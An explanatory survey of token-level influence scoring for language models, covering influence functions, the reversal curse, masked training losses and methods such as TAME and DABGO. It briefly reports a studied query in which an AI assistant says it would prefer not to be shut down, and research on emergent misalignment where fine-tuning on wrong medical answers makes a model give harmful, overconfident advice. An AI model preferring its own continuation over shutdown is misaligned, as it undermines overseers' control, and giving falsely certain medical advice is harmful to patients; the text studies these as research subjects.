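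For a token's role as context, Grosse and colleagues multiply its embedding by 1 + ε and calculate how the passage's influence changes with ε. This is the input score. Done directly, it would again take a separate calculation for each token. But the order of the two derivatives doesn't matter, so one can first differentiate the passage's log-probability with respect to ε, and then see how the result changes between θ and θ′:

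input score of xⱼ ≈ [gⱼ(θ′) − gⱼ(θ)] / α, where gⱼ(θ) = d log p(z; θ)/dε for token j

gⱼ measures how strongly the predictions in the passage depend on the size of token j's embedding. Backpropagation, which computes gradients in training, finds gⱼ for every token in one backward pass, so computing all the input scores takes two backward passes. If "Water" has a high input score, nudging the model towards the query's answer makes its predictions in the passage depend more on that word.

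The tokens' input scores needn't add up to the passage's influence of 8 units, so they aren't shares of it. Suppose shrinking the embedding of "Water" by 1% lowers the influence from 8 to 7.93, and doing the same to "composed" lowers it from 8 to 7.96. Their input scores are 7 and 4, which total 11. As with prompt words, two tokens that are useful only together can each get credit for the same effect.

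The input score measures the effect of shrinking a token's embedding slightly, not of erasing it. A network's response to an embedding isn't linear, so the score can't simply be extrapolated to erasure, which would assume that the first 1% of the embedding matters as much as the last. The influence formula is linear in each token's loss term, so within that formula the target score gives the exact effect of dropping the term. Neither score covers removing the token entirely, which may have effects that appear only when the token is gone as both input and target.

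| Score | What it measures | Computation for all tokens | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position score | Updates that arise at a position | One gradient, split by position | "of" 4, "Water" 3, "composed" 1 |
| Target score | The token's own loss term | Two forward passes | "hydrogen" 8 |
| Input score | The size of the token's embedding | Two backward passes | "Water" 7, "composed" 4 |

### How the scores differ on real passages

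Grosse and colleagues compared the three scores on two passages, using the 52-billion-parameter model. In the car passage, the position score was high for "of", as in the invented table. The input score was highest for "water", and the target score for "hydrogen".

The other query came from a conversation in which a user asks an AI assistant whether it consents to being shut down, and the assistant replies that it would prefer to continue existing. One of the most influential passages describes a man dying of thirst in a desert who encounters a snake. The position score highlighted words such as "he" and "well", while the target score highlighted "monster" and "anything to drink", which relate more clearly to survival.

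This evidence is encouraging but thin, because it covers only two passages and the test was whether the highlighted words looked relevant to a reader. That test is reasonable for the water passage, where we know which words state the fact. In the desert passage, nobody knows which words ought to matter, and "monster" might just be a more satisfying answer than "well". The experiments in which the team rewrote short synthetic sentences and measured the influence again are more controlled.

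The position score's highlights fall one token early, because the update for predicting a word arises at the word before it. In a passage about President George Washington, the heatmap colors "President" when the useful prediction is "George". Moving every score one token to the right only partly corrects this, as the invented table shows. The 4 units at "of" would move to "hydrogen", where they belong, but the 3 units at "Water" would move to "is", even though they also come from predicting "hydrogen".

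Attention can move the highlights further from the words that matter. For instance, a model might gather information about a sentence at its full stop and use it from there in later predictions. Much of the influence would then arise at the full stop, even if deleting it would make little difference. Target scores avoid this problem because they include the influence on a prediction from all positions.

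Grosse and colleagues also found the signs of position scores hard to interpret, likely because contributions cancel. The update at each position combines contributions from all later predictions, so a score of 1 could be the sum of +5 from one word and −4 from another. The sign of a target score is easier to interpret because it shows whether training on that token would make the query's answer more or less probable. They mostly use position scores to find which sentence or paragraph of a long passage matters, for which an error of a few tokens is harmless.

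### Later uses of token scores

Anders and colleagues similarly use token scores as an aid to reading. They traced the responses of six small open models to 100 prompts. For the top documents, they display only the sentences whose average token score is at least 10% of the highest token score in the document.

Kreer and colleagues wanted to measure the influence of each training token on each token of the query. With classical methods, each query token needs its own v because it has its own gradient. The training tokens don't need separate scoring passes, as the shortcut by Grosse and colleagues shows, although Kreer and colleagues write that every token would. Their method instead samples many sets of weights close to the trained ones and records every token's loss under each. If the losses of two tokens tend to rise and fall together, the method treats one as influencing the other. With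 a 2.8-billion-parameter model, it linked "She" with the French "elle" and "3" with "three".

The results were less clear for whole passages. The researchers reused a query from Grosse and colleagues in which an assistant describes its objective function, and ranked 400 training passages by both their own method and EK-FAC. The top passages from both methods were hard to make sense of. Under the researchers' own method, much of the influence came from tokens that the query and the training passages shared, including full stops, which were common in both. The small model and the small pool of passages may both have contributed to these results.

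Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) tested token-level scores by retraining in *Bergson*, the paper that introduces the library of that name. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 130 million tokens, mostly biosecurity text, and scored each token by its effect on a biosecurity test. They then retrained without the top-scoring 10% of tokens. The loss on the test rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed a random 10%, so the scores identified tokens that mattered as a group. These scores came from MAGIC, which differentiates through the entire training run and needs no estimate of the curvature. The result doesn't carry over to EK-FAC, whose scores for whole passages matched retraining far less closely in the same paper.

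Kou, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?*, applied target scores to reasoning data. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 17,000 problems with long worked solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. Their query was the average log-probability of 100 correct answers. They took the 100 most influential training examples for mathematics and for code, and marked the top 5% of tokens in each group. In mathematics these were mostly logical connectors such as "Wait", "However" and "Therefore". In code they were headings, the markers around code blocks, and syntax such as function definitions. Openers in the worked solutions, such as "Okay, so I", also scored highly.

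Kou and colleagues conclude that mathematical reasoning relies more on logical discourse and code reasoning more on explicit structure. That may be right, but the scores would probably look similar anyway, because, as Yu and colleagues pointed out, a token the model can already predict has almost no gradient. After a step in a calculation, the text could continue in many ways, so "Wait" is hard to predict, while the digits of a number copied from the line above are easy to predict. Those digits may be essential to the next step, but Kou and colleagues say their score ignores a token's role as context.

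Influential tokens may also reflect the format of an answer more than the reasoning in it. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) rewrote the questions of five benchmarks into seven answer formats, including true/false, multiple choice and JSON, a structured data format. They then compared the gradients of the answers using cosine similarity corrected for noise, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The similarity was about 0.4 between different benchmarks in the same type of format, but about 0 between the same questions in two different types of format. This pattern appeared in averages over eight models from four families, and it held from early pretraining onwards in the models whose training history they examined.

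Their test used whole answers and plain gradient similarity, without a curvature matrix, so it doesn't show that Kou and colleagues' token scores are wrong. But it suggests checking whether solutions with the same reasoning but different headings and openers produce different top tokens. If they did, the scores would be tracking format.

Kou and colleagues scored sentences in a more direct way. They deleted a sentence from a training example, recomputed the influence of what was left, and took the difference:

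I(sentence) = I(z) − I(z without the sentence)

Unlike a target score, deleting a sentence removes it as context as well as removing its loss terms, and it still requires no retraining. In one example the researchers examined closely, deleting the attempt at another approach after the right answer lowered the influence more than deleting the check of the work. They then retrained the model on data without this extra exploration, and accuracy on a mathematics test fell from 77.2% to 73.8%. They did not run a comparable test on "Wait" or "Therefore".

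## Removing the question words or the answer words from a passage

A researcher can change the words in a passage and compute its influence score again, instead of dividing the original score among the words. Kou and colleagues did this by deleting sentences from worked solutions. In an earlier experiment with short invented sentences, Grosse and colleagues found that removing the question words greatly lowers the score if the answer comes last, but barely changes it if the answer comes first.

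The experiment was prompted by a pattern in real training text. For the prompt "The first President of the United States was", with the completion "George Washington", the most influential passages consistently mentioned the office before the name. For the larger models, these passages varied a good deal in phrasing but kept the same order. Grosse acknowledged in a talk, *Studying LLM Generalization through Influence Functions* (2023), that the training text may simply use that order more often. To find out, the team wrote its own sentences and varied them one feature at a time.

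### Two invented facts

The team invented two facts. One is "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff", and the other is "Gleem is composed of hydrogenium and oxium". In the queries, "Zorald Pfaff" and "hydrogenium and oxium" are the completions, and the words before them are the prompts. Because the names are fictional, a sentence can help only by teaching the model a new association. They report that real facts gave similar results.

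They computed the influence of many versions of each sentence on its query, using models of several sizes. Both facts showed the same pattern:

| Version of the sentence | Estimated influence on the query |
|---|---|
| Reworded, with the answer still after the question words | About as high as an exact copy |
| Answer removed | Near zero |
| Meaning changed | Lower |
| Unrelated text | Near zero |
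| Order reversed, so that the answer comes first | Much lower, but above zero |
| Order reversed and question words removed | About the same as the reversed sentence |

These are estimates of the effect of adding each sentence to the training text. The team never trained a model on any of these sentences.

The high scores for rewordings suggest that the model is not just memorizing one string of words. When the answer is removed, the score is near zero, even though the passage may still contain most of the prompt. A sentence about Astrobia's first president that never names him does not train the model to produce his name.

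"Zorald Pfaff was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia" contains the whole fact and has a score above zero, but the score stayed the same when the researchers removed "first President of the Republic of Astrobia". All of the sentence's influence seems to come from the name rather than from the statement about the presidency. Training on "Zorald Pfaff" in any sentence makes that string a little more probable everywhere, including after the query's prompt. Likewise, removing "gleem" from the reversed version of the other sentence had essentially no effect.

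Removing the question words from the original sentence would leave roughly the bare name. The original sentence scores far higher than the bare name, so the question words matter a great deal in the original order.

A passage that names Pfaff first and his office second can therefore get a positive influence score without having taught the model the connection between them. Someone ranking training passages by influence would naturally assume that it had, because both appear in the passage, but removing the question words and scoring it again would show that it hadn't.

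### What each order trains

The loss shows why the two orders differ. Write Q for the question words and A for the answer. Leaving out small connecting words, the losses on the two sentences are

L(Q, then A) = −log p(Q) − log p(A | Q)

L(A, then Q) = −log p(A) − log p(Q | A)

The query measures log p(A | Q), and only the first loss contains that term. If we remove A from the first sentence, the loss becomes −log p(Q), which trains the model to predict the question about Astrobia's president but not the answer.

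In the second sentence, the name comes before any mention of Astrobia, so minimizing −log p(A) only makes the name more probable in general. The question words appear in the last term, which trains the model to continue "Zorald Pfaff was" with the office. Removing them deletes that term but hardly changes the score. By this estimate, learning to predict the office from the name gives the model almost no help in predicting the name from the office.

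We can describe the same thing in terms of targets and context. The question words are context for the answer when the question comes first, but they become targets when the order is reversed, with the answer as their context.

### English and Mandarin

The effect extends beyond simple statements of fact. Another query was an English paragraph about playing frisbee with a dog, followed by its Mandarin translation. The 100 most influential passages were mostly English statements followed by Mandarin translations. When Grosse and colleagues swapped the order of the two languages in these passages, the influence fell by at least a factor of ten.

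The score for the example printed in full fell by less, from 0.116 to 0.030. However, the Mandarin text alone scored 0.020. If we subtract that from both scores, the English text added 0.096 when it came first and 0.010 when it came second, a nearly tenfold difference.

A passage's estimated influence on a large model can carry over from one language to another, though not from one word order to the other. The team translated its query about shutting down an AI assistant into Korean and Turkish, then measured the influence of ten English passages on the translations. The passages had almost no influence for the smallest model, but for the 52-billion-parameter model they influenced the translations about as strongly as they influenced the English original.

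### A possible mechanism

Grosse and colleagues suggest an explanation based on the model's layers, the stages through which it processes text. When the model reads "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was", the lower layers begin to identify what the words refer to, and later layers build more abstract representations. When it predicts "Zorald Pfaff", the upper layers determine the exact tokens. In the reversed sentence, the lower layers process the name and the upper layers produce the office.

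Training on the reversed sentence would change how the lower layers process the name Pfaff when it appears in the input, but answering the query depends on how the upper layers produce that name as output. Because each layer normally has its own weights, an update to the lower layers would not directly change the upper ones.

The experiment doesn't test this hypothesis. Grosse and colleagues also say that models might learn to generalize across word orders during training in ways that influence functions don't capture. The scores would also miss any link stored in the attention weights or embeddings, which the calculation holds fixed.

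### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, tested the same asymmetry by training models. They fine-tuned GPT-3, which means they trained the existing model further, on statements about fictitious celebrities. An example is "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". In one group of 30 facts the name always came before the description, and in another group of 30 it always came after. Each fact appeared in 30 different wordings. The researchers then asked about the facts in both directions, using prompts that were not in the training text. The largest model, with 175 billion parameters, gave these results:

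| Order in training | Accuracy in the same order | Accuracy in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% figure is low partly because a description is harder to reproduce word for word than a name.

A model might learn a little about the reverse direction and still answer incorrectly, so the researchers also measured probabilities. For facts trained with the name first, they gave the model the description and compared the log-probability of the correct name with that of a random name from the same training set. This is much like removing the question words from the reversed Astrobia sentence. Training makes all the names in the set more likely, so any extra probability for the correct one would have to come from its link to the description.

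There was no sign of such a link. In 11 of 12 runs across four model sizes, the correct name was slightly less probable on average than the random one, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

Berglund and colleagues added 30 other facts that appeared in both orders, hoping the model would learn the general pattern. They also varied the training settings and, with a small GPT-3 model, increased the training set to 40,000 documents. Reverse accuracy still stayed close to zero.

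In their other fine-tuning experiment, some Llama models trained on instructions of the form "Answer <question> with <answer>", and others on "Answer with <answer> when you see <question>". When asked the questions directly, the models that had seen the question first answered more than 80% correctly, while those that had seen the answer first got less than 7%, which was probably chance.

The models can reverse a fact when it appears in the prompt. In that test, seven of eight GPT-3 results were 100%, and the other was 97%. The failure therefore comes from what training puts into the weights, not from a general inability to infer "B is A" from "A is B".

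In his talk, Grosse describes the fine-tuning results as experimental support for what his team had hypothesized from influence scores. The results support the direction of the effect, but they can't confirm the size of any score, because the two teams used different models and facts. Fine-tuning on a few thousand sentences also differs from pretraining. Berglund and colleagues point to work by Allen-Zhu and Li, who trained models from scratch on synthetic data and found the same failure.

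The influence formula also treats the training passage and the query symmetrically, which real training may not do. *Empirical influence functions to understand the logic of fine-tuning* (2024) reports that influence between pairs of examples was generally asymmetric in fine-tuning large language models. However, the asymmetries did not follow logic, and the researchers did not find that the models correctly handled transitive relations, categories or causes.

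### When models do learn the reverse

"A is B" and "B is A" are different strings, and the training loss doesn't require a model to give them related probabilities. But writers often state a fact both ways, so a good learner would assign a higher probability to one after seeing the other. Swapping two names can produce a false statement, as when "Alice's mother is Carol" becomes "Carol's mother is Alice". *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) therefore considers only reverse questions whose answers follow from the original fact.

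*Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) attributes models' reversal failures to word order rather than to a failure to understand inverse relations such as husband and wife. It separates the two explanations in controlled experiments on facts drawn from a knowledge graph, a structured set of entities and relations. When the training data contained both orders, forward and reverse accuracy were nearly identical.

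An obvious remedy is therefore to supply the missing order. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on each text twice, once forwards and once backwards, keeping the names of people and things intact. This greatly improved performance on reversal tasks. They argue that adding more ordinary text, even trillions of tokens, will not solve the problem because so many facts are rare.

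Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, investigated what the model has to predict for reversal to work. Most facts in their training data appeared in both directions, but the test facts appeared in only one. Ordinary training scored close to 0% on the reverse questions. The researchers compared it with two methods that hide words:

- BERT-style training hides some words of a sentence and has the model fill them in from the words on both sides.
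- Masked fine-tuning gives an ordinary left-to-right model the sentence twice, first with some words hidden and then in full. Only the full copy counts toward the loss.

If masked fine-tuning hides the name in the sentence about Daphne Barrington, the model reads "is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" and then has to predict "Daphne Barrington" at the start of the full copy. The words that later form the reverse question now come before the answer.

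To check that this was what helped, Coda-Forno and colleagues trained again without ever hiding the entity that answers the reverse question:

| Test | BERT-style training | Masked fine-tuning | Answer never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract facts, trained from scratch | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons between nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Fictional celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

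In the last column, masked fine-tuning still had a loss on the answer, which appears in the full copy, but the model could reproduce the answer from the first copy without needing the question words. A loss on the answer is therefore not enough if the model can predict the answer without using the relation. This fits the Astrobia result, where the name also has a loss term in the reversed sentence, but the model has not yet read the question words when it predicts the name.

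For BERT-style training, hiding the answer alone did not reliably work either. On the abstract facts, only hiding both entities did.

Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared the activations for a fact with those for its reverse. The two were far apart, whereas if training had produced a single representation of the fact, they should have been close together or at least related in some regular way. A linear classifier also couldn't tell the step between a fact and its reverse apart from the step between that fact and certain other facts. The researchers conclude that the model probably stores the two directions separately, though they note that a nonlinear connection remains possible.

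### Learning the reverse without seeing it

A proof for a simplified one-layer model suggests why ordinary training on "A is B" doesn't teach a model to go from B to A. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* summarizes the proof, which shows that this training strengthens the weight from A to B but not the weight from B to A. If the weights start at zero, the probability of B given A approaches one, while the probability of A given B never exceeds that of a random guess.

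Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, found that this can change if the training data also contains statements linking each name to itself, such as "The name of Alice is Alice". These statements add no information about who is married to whom, but they change which set of weights is the simplest fit to the data.

A simplified version of their argument needs only two names. Let each entry in the table be the strength of the link from the name the model reads to the name it produces:

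| | Reads "Alice" | Reads "Bob" |
|---|---|---|
| Produces "Alice" | a | x |
| Produces "Bob" | 1 | b |

Training on "Alice's husband is Bob" sets the matrix's lower-left entry to 1. The entry x represents the reverse link, from Bob to Alice. In the one-layer model, training tends towards the solution with the smallest nuclear norm, a measure of a matrix's size that favors simple patterns. With nothing else to learn, a and b are zero and the norm is 1 + |x|, which is smallest when x = 0. The model therefore tends not to learn the reverse link, a failure known as the reversal curse.

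The identity statements require a and b to be positive, say 1 each. The norm is then about 2.24 if x = 0 but exactly 2 if x = 1, because a table of all ones is a simpler pattern than a table with one zero. Filling in the reverse link now lowers the norm, even though no training example requires that link.

The plain identity statements did not work in a real language model, which is much more complicated. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with a billion parameters on 100 made-up couples. With statements such as "The name of Alice is Alice", the model never learned the reverse. They then replaced these with statements such as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and repeated each forward fact six times. Accuracy on questions such as "The wife of Bob is?" rose from around zero to about 50%.

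Accuracy was nearly 100% when the names were single-token numbers, but 10% when the names were three tokens long. The model also tended to learn a shortcut of copying the name it had just read, so it answered that Bob's wife is Bob.

This complicates Coda-Forno and colleagues' conclusion that reversal requires predicting the answer from the reverse question's words. Ma and colleagues never trained the model to produce "Alice" after "The wife of Bob", but they did train it to produce "Alice" after "The wife of Alice's husband", which describes Bob without naming him. The two phrases may be close enough for the model to sometimes substitute one for the other. Making "Alice" a target was clearly not sufficient, since the plain identity statement did that too.

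### Loss on the question, the answer or both

Developers make a related choice when they fine-tune a model on questions and answers. They can compute the loss on the question, the answer or both:

L = −w_Q log p(Q) − w_A log p(A | Q)

Each w is 1 if that part counts toward the loss and 0 if the developer masks it. Berglund and colleagues computed the loss on the whole text in their GPT-3 experiments, so masking didn't cause the reversal failures they found.

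Setting w_Q = 0 removes the question words from the loss but leaves them in the context, so the model is still trained directly to predict the answer. Masking the question should therefore do limited harm to the model's ability to answer it, although the model may lose whatever else it would have learned by predicting the question's words. For example, it would get no practice at producing those words, which it would need to do to answer a reverse question.

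When the answer's loss is masked (w_A = 0), the effect depends on what follows the answer. If nothing follows, no later prediction uses the answer as context, so masking its loss is equivalent to deleting it. The Astrobia results suggest that such an example should have close to zero influence on the answer.

If there is text after the answer, masking the answer's loss leaves it with a role as context. Sin, Bhardwaj and Poria (2026), in *Post-Reasoning*, trained models this way. They worked with models that answer immediately, without writing out their reasoning first. Each training example had a question x, its answer y and a justification c₁, …, c_T that came after the answer. Only the justification counted toward the loss:

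L = −Σᵢ log p(cᵢ | x, y, c₁, …, cᵢ₋₁)

The researchers fine-tuned ten open models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, on about 3,500 mathematical problems. Each model wrote its own justifications for the training data. In 91% of cases across nine benchmarks, the fine-tuned models answered more accurately than the original models did with ordinary prompts.

Some of the improvement came from the prompt. Telling the untrained models to answer first and then justify the answer improved accuracy in 83% of cases. Training beat this prompt in 73% of cases, though the benefit varied. On a mathematics competition for younger students, a Gemma model with 12 billion parameters scored 16.0% with an ordinary prompt, 17.2% with the new prompt and 24.6% after training. On a set of graduate-level science questions, an 8-billion-parameter Ministral model scored 36.2% with an ordinary prompt, 38.0% with the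 new prompt and 35.5% after training.

Answers can improve even when the model gets no training signal for predicting them, because the loss on a word changes the weights through every earlier position, as the division of influence scores by position showed. To predict a justification, the model has to process the question in a useful way, and the answer depends on the same processing. Sin and colleagues suggest that a model that will have to justify its answer already computes some of the justification while producing the answer.

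The experiment doesn't show that masking the answer's loss caused the improvement, because the main experiments don't include a comparison with models trained on the same examples with the answer's loss left on. The gain could come from the justifications, and the masking could have made no difference or even reduced it. The answer may also not be fully masked. The researchers asked for proof-style justifications that did not reveal the answer too early, so some probably state it later, where it counts toward the loss.

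The result also conflicts less with the Astrobia experiment than it appears to. A model can work out the answer to a mathematical problem from the question, and practice with justifications may make it better at doing so. But it can't infer an arbitrary fact like the name "Zorald Pfaff" by reasoning about the Republic of Astrobia. It has to learn such a fact from text that contains it, so masking the loss on the answer is likely to do much more damage.

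## Scoring tokens by comparing versions of a model

The shortcut for target scores runs a training passage through two slightly different sets of weights and takes the difference between each token's two log-probabilities. Several other methods do the same with other pairs of models, and the choice of pair determines what a token's score means.

### Before and after fine-tuning

Masud and Parvez's method, TAME, compares a model before and after fine-tuning. They studied emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on flawed data in one narrow field starts giving harmful answers in others. Their main example was a Llama model with 8 billion parameters that other researchers had fine-tuned on 7,049 medical questions with fluent but wrong answers. They set aside 200 of these examples and scored all 409,330 tokens in the remaining answers.

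The fine-tuning used LoRA, a technique that leaves the original weights θ₀ alone and stores the change Δθ separately. One can therefore apply any fraction λ of the change by running the model with weights θ₀ + λΔθ. If ℓᵢ(λ) is the log-probability of token i at that setting, its two scores are

local score = [ℓᵢ(0.25) − ℓᵢ(0)] / 0.25

total score = ℓᵢ(1) − ℓᵢ(0)

Suppose the original model gives "fine" a probability of 0.05 in "It's fine to skip a dose", and this rises to 0.08 with a quarter of the change applied and 0.40 with all of it. The local score, which estimates how fast the log-probability starts to rise as the change is applied, is about 1.9. The total score, which is the overall rise in log-probability, is about 2.1. Running each of the three versions once over an answer gives both scores for all its tokens, without computing gradients.

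Masud and Parvez rank tokens by total score and use the local score as a check. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.81. Much of the effect comes from a small share of tokens. Counting only positive scores, the top 1% of tokens account for 9.6% of the sum, the top 5% for 32%, and the top 10% for about half. In a similar Qwen model, the top 5% account for 31%.

### Words of unwarranted certainty

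Masud and Parvez sorted the tokens into four groups: medical vocabulary, words that express assurance or generality, function words, and everything else. In Llama, medical words make up 2.9% of the tokens but only 0.44% of the total score of the top-scoring 1%. Assurance and generality words make up 5.3% of the tokens and 12.9% of that score. High-scoring examples include "completely", "perfectly", "safe", "unnecessary" and "usually", which Masud and Parvez interpret as stating the advice with more certainty than it deserves. They acknowledge that their list of assurance and generality words is crude. It also contains "not", "should" and "healthy", which careful medical advice uses too.

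These words might also score highly just because they are hard to predict. A log-probability can't rise above zero, so a token's total score can't exceed its surprisal under the original model. A token that starts with a probability of 0.9 can gain at most 0.11 in log-probability, while one that starts at 0.01 can gain up to 4.6. The local score has a similar bias, because gradients shrink for tokens the model already expects. If a patient asks about insulin, the word "insulin" in the answer is easy to predict, but "perfectly" rarely is. In Llama, scores correlated with surprisal at 0.68.

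Masud and Parvez therefore split the tokens into five groups by surprisal. Within each group, they divided the certainty words' share of the top-scoring tokens by their share of all tokens. A ratio above 1 means certainty words are among the top-scoring tokens more often than other tokens of similar surprisal.

| Model | Least surprising fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Most surprising fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
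| Llama | 1.76 | 1.03 | 1.86 | 2.18 | 2.02 |
| Llama, after subtracting each answer's average score | 1.14 | 0.84 | 1.49 | 2.02 | 2.01 |
| Qwen | 1.10 | 0.78 | 1.07 | 1.59 | 1.59 |

The finding holds under this control in Llama but mostly not in Qwen, where the median ratio is 1.10 and drops to 0.77 after subtracting each answer's average. Qwen's ratios are still well above 1 in the two most surprising groups, so rarity may not fully explain the result there. The two models' scores for individual words correlate at 0.72, but this could be partly because the same words are hard for both models to predict.

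The medical words may have taught the model more than their low scores suggest. The token that states a fact can be one the model predicts confidently, and Yu and colleagues found that ordinary gradients can obscure such tokens because they include a factor of (1 − p), which is small when the token's predicted probability p is high. In one of their tests with invented facts, ranking documents by gradient similarity recovered 1% of the documents that had taught the model the answer. Using the gradient of the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which lacks that factor, raised this to 35%. When they also kept only each document's ten highest token scores, it reached 100%.

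### A score without a query

TAME's local score has nearly the same formula as the target score:

target score = v · ∇log p(xₜ)

local score ≈ Δθ · ∇log p(xₜ)

Both scores measure how quickly a training token becomes more probable as the weights move in some direction. For the target score, that direction is v, which makes the answer to a particular query more likely. For TAME, it is Δθ, the entire change that fine-tuning made to the weights. TAME's formula contains no query, so it shows which tokens fine-tuning made more likely but doesn't identify the ones that caused a particular harmful answer.

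A high score doesn't even mean that the token contributed much to its own rise in probability. If fine-tuning consisted of small, plain gradient steps, Δθ would be roughly proportional to the sum of ∇log p(xⱼ) over all the training tokens j. The local score of token i would then be proportional to

Σⱼ ∇log p(xᵢ) · ∇log p(xⱼ)

The token's own term is one of more than 400,000. Training on "perfectly" in many other answers makes the word more probable in a given answer, so that occurrence could keep a high score even if deleting it would make no difference to the model. This is one reason Masud and Parvez warn that their scores are not leave-token-out influence.

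The same comparison can pick out words in text unrelated to the fine-tuning. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) ran original and fine-tuned models on ordinary web text and recorded which tokens in the whole vocabulary the fine-tuned model favored more than the original did at each position. One model had learned false facts about baking cakes and about comments in Python code. The tokens that rose most included "Cake", "culinary" and "Code", along with fragments of capitalized words, which matched the headings of the training documents. The method can help show what a model was fine-tuned on, but it can't locate the training words responsible, because it scores tokens on web text rather than on the training documents.

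Developers also use the subtraction to choose which tokens to train on. *Token Cleaning* (Pang, Di and colleagues, 2025) explains that a rise in a token's probability is evidence that the fine-tuning data was good if we trust that the token is the right next word, or that the token is worth learning if we trust that the fine-tuned model is better than the original. The paper makes the second assumption and keeps the high-scoring tokens. Neither assumption holds for bad medical advice, where the text is wrong and the fine-tuned model is worse. Masud and Parvez treat the high-scoring tokens as possible causes of the model's answers, and test them by masking their loss and retraining.

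*ssToken* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares a model partway through fine-tuning with an earlier version of itself to show what it has been learning. An older method, Rho-1, instead compares the current model with a reference model trained on high-quality text to estimate how much the current model could still improve on each token. Qin and colleagues also point out that a token can help predict later words even if its own loss is a poor measure of its importance, so they add a second score based on how strongly each answer token attends to the prompt.

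A different comparison model can bring the score closer to a counterfactual. *TRAP* (2026), a study of how language models memorize private text, splits the training data in half and trains one model on each half in the same way. It compares the two models' probabilities for text that only one of them saw. Both models learn the general task, so the difference mostly reflects what that text added. If the bad medical advice were split this way, both models would presumably learn to call things "perfectly safe", and those words would score much lower than they do under TAME.

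One such pair gives an unbiased but noisy estimate of how including a text affects the model's ability to predict that same text. It doesn't measure the effect on the model's answer to some other question, so the comparison is better suited to detecting memorization than to explaining an answer. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) compares a model with a reference model token by token to judge whether a text was in the training data. The method uses only positions where the model's top guess is wrong, and divides the total rise in log-probability by the total fall.

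### Copies pushed towards and away from an answer

Berdoz and colleagues' method, DABGO, does include a query, because it compares a copy of the model pushed towards a generated text with a copy pushed away from it. If the weights of these copies are θ_toward and θ_away, the score of training token xₜ is

σ(xₜ) = | log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ_toward) − log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ_away) |

Because token scores have no sign, they don't add up to the passage's score, which is the absolute difference in average loss. If one token's log-probability is 0.3 higher under θ_toward and another's is 0.3 lower, both score 0.3, but a passage containing only those two tokens scores zero.

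DABGO measures how training on the query changes the model's predictions of the training text, although the question is how training on the text changes the model's answer to the query. Ko, Kang and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Mirrored Influence Hypothesis* that the two effects are closely related. They are identical in the influence formula because the formula is symmetric. Ko and colleagues also measured both effects by training image classifiers. The correlations between them were 0.97 to 1.00 on three datasets for single images and a simple statistical model, and 0.86 to 0.98 for groups of images and small neural networks.

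The neural network test was fairly easy because the groups ranged from no wrong labels to all wrong labels. Ko and colleagues chose this range to make the effects stand out from the randomness of training. The results are for whole images, and the hypothesis may hold less well for language models, since the fine-tuning study in the previous section found that influence between pairs of examples was generally asymmetric.

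Berdoz and colleagues tested DABGO on two small models that they trained from scratch, one on Wikipedia abstracts and the other on books from Project Gutenberg. For each generated text, they retrieved the highest-scoring training passages, trained the original model on them for a single step, and measured how much the text's probability changed in either direction:

| How the passages were chosen | Wikipedia, top 1 | Wikipedia, top 20 | Gutenberg, top 1 | Gutenberg, top 20 |
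|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 1.6% | 8.9% | 42.9% | 42.8% |
| BM25, which matches words | 159.1% | 68.3% | 75.7% | 104.4% |
| TrackStar, which compares gradients | 3.9% | 10.3% | 61.7% | 60.6% |
| Gecko, which compares text embeddings | 43.5% | 14.5% | 127.5% | 258.5% |
| DABGO | 133.8% | 76.7% | 98.3% | 470.7% |

DABGO outperformed the other methods with 20 passages, but simple word matching found a better single passage on Wikipedia, and Gecko found a better one on Gutenberg. Using both copies of the model also helped. With the top three Wikipedia passages, the change was 101% using both copies, 83% using only the copy pushed away from the text, and 23% using only the copy pushed towards it.

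This test favors DABGO somewhat because, by the symmetry argument, DABGO selects roughly the passages on which a training step would change the query most, and the test measures that change. Berdoz and colleagues also retrained the Gutenberg model without the top passages for four generated texts. Removing DABGO's choices raised the loss on those texts more than removing the other methods' choices did. These results support the passage rankings, but there is no corresponding test of the token scores.

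The method needs two full passes over the training text, which Berdoz and colleagues consider impractical for large commercial models. It still takes less compute than calculating a gradient for every passage. In one test by Ko and colleagues on an image model, calculating gradients took up to 11 times as long as running the model.

### Many sampled versions

Kreer and colleagues' Bayesian influence functions replace the pair of models with thousands of versions. Starting from the trained weights, their procedure takes many small steps. Each step combines a gradient from a random batch of training text, a pull back towards the starting point and some random noise. For the language examples they collected 5,000 sets of weights in this way. The influence of training token s on query token r is

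influence(s, r) = −Cov(ℓₛ, ℓᵣ)

where ℓₛ and ℓᵣ are the losses on the two tokens, and the covariance is over the sampled versions. A negative influence means that giving the training token more weight would lower the loss on the query token.

This definition is finer than the gradient one. A target score measures a training token's influence on the whole completion, while a Bayesian score measures its influence on a single query token. If the completion is "hydrogen and oxygen", the Bayesian scores could show which of the three words the training word "oxygen" helped the model predict. For a three-token completion and a 512-token training passage, the gradient method gives 512 scores and the Bayesian method gives 1,536. Adding up the Bayesian scores over the three query tokens gives one number per training token, as in the gradient definition.

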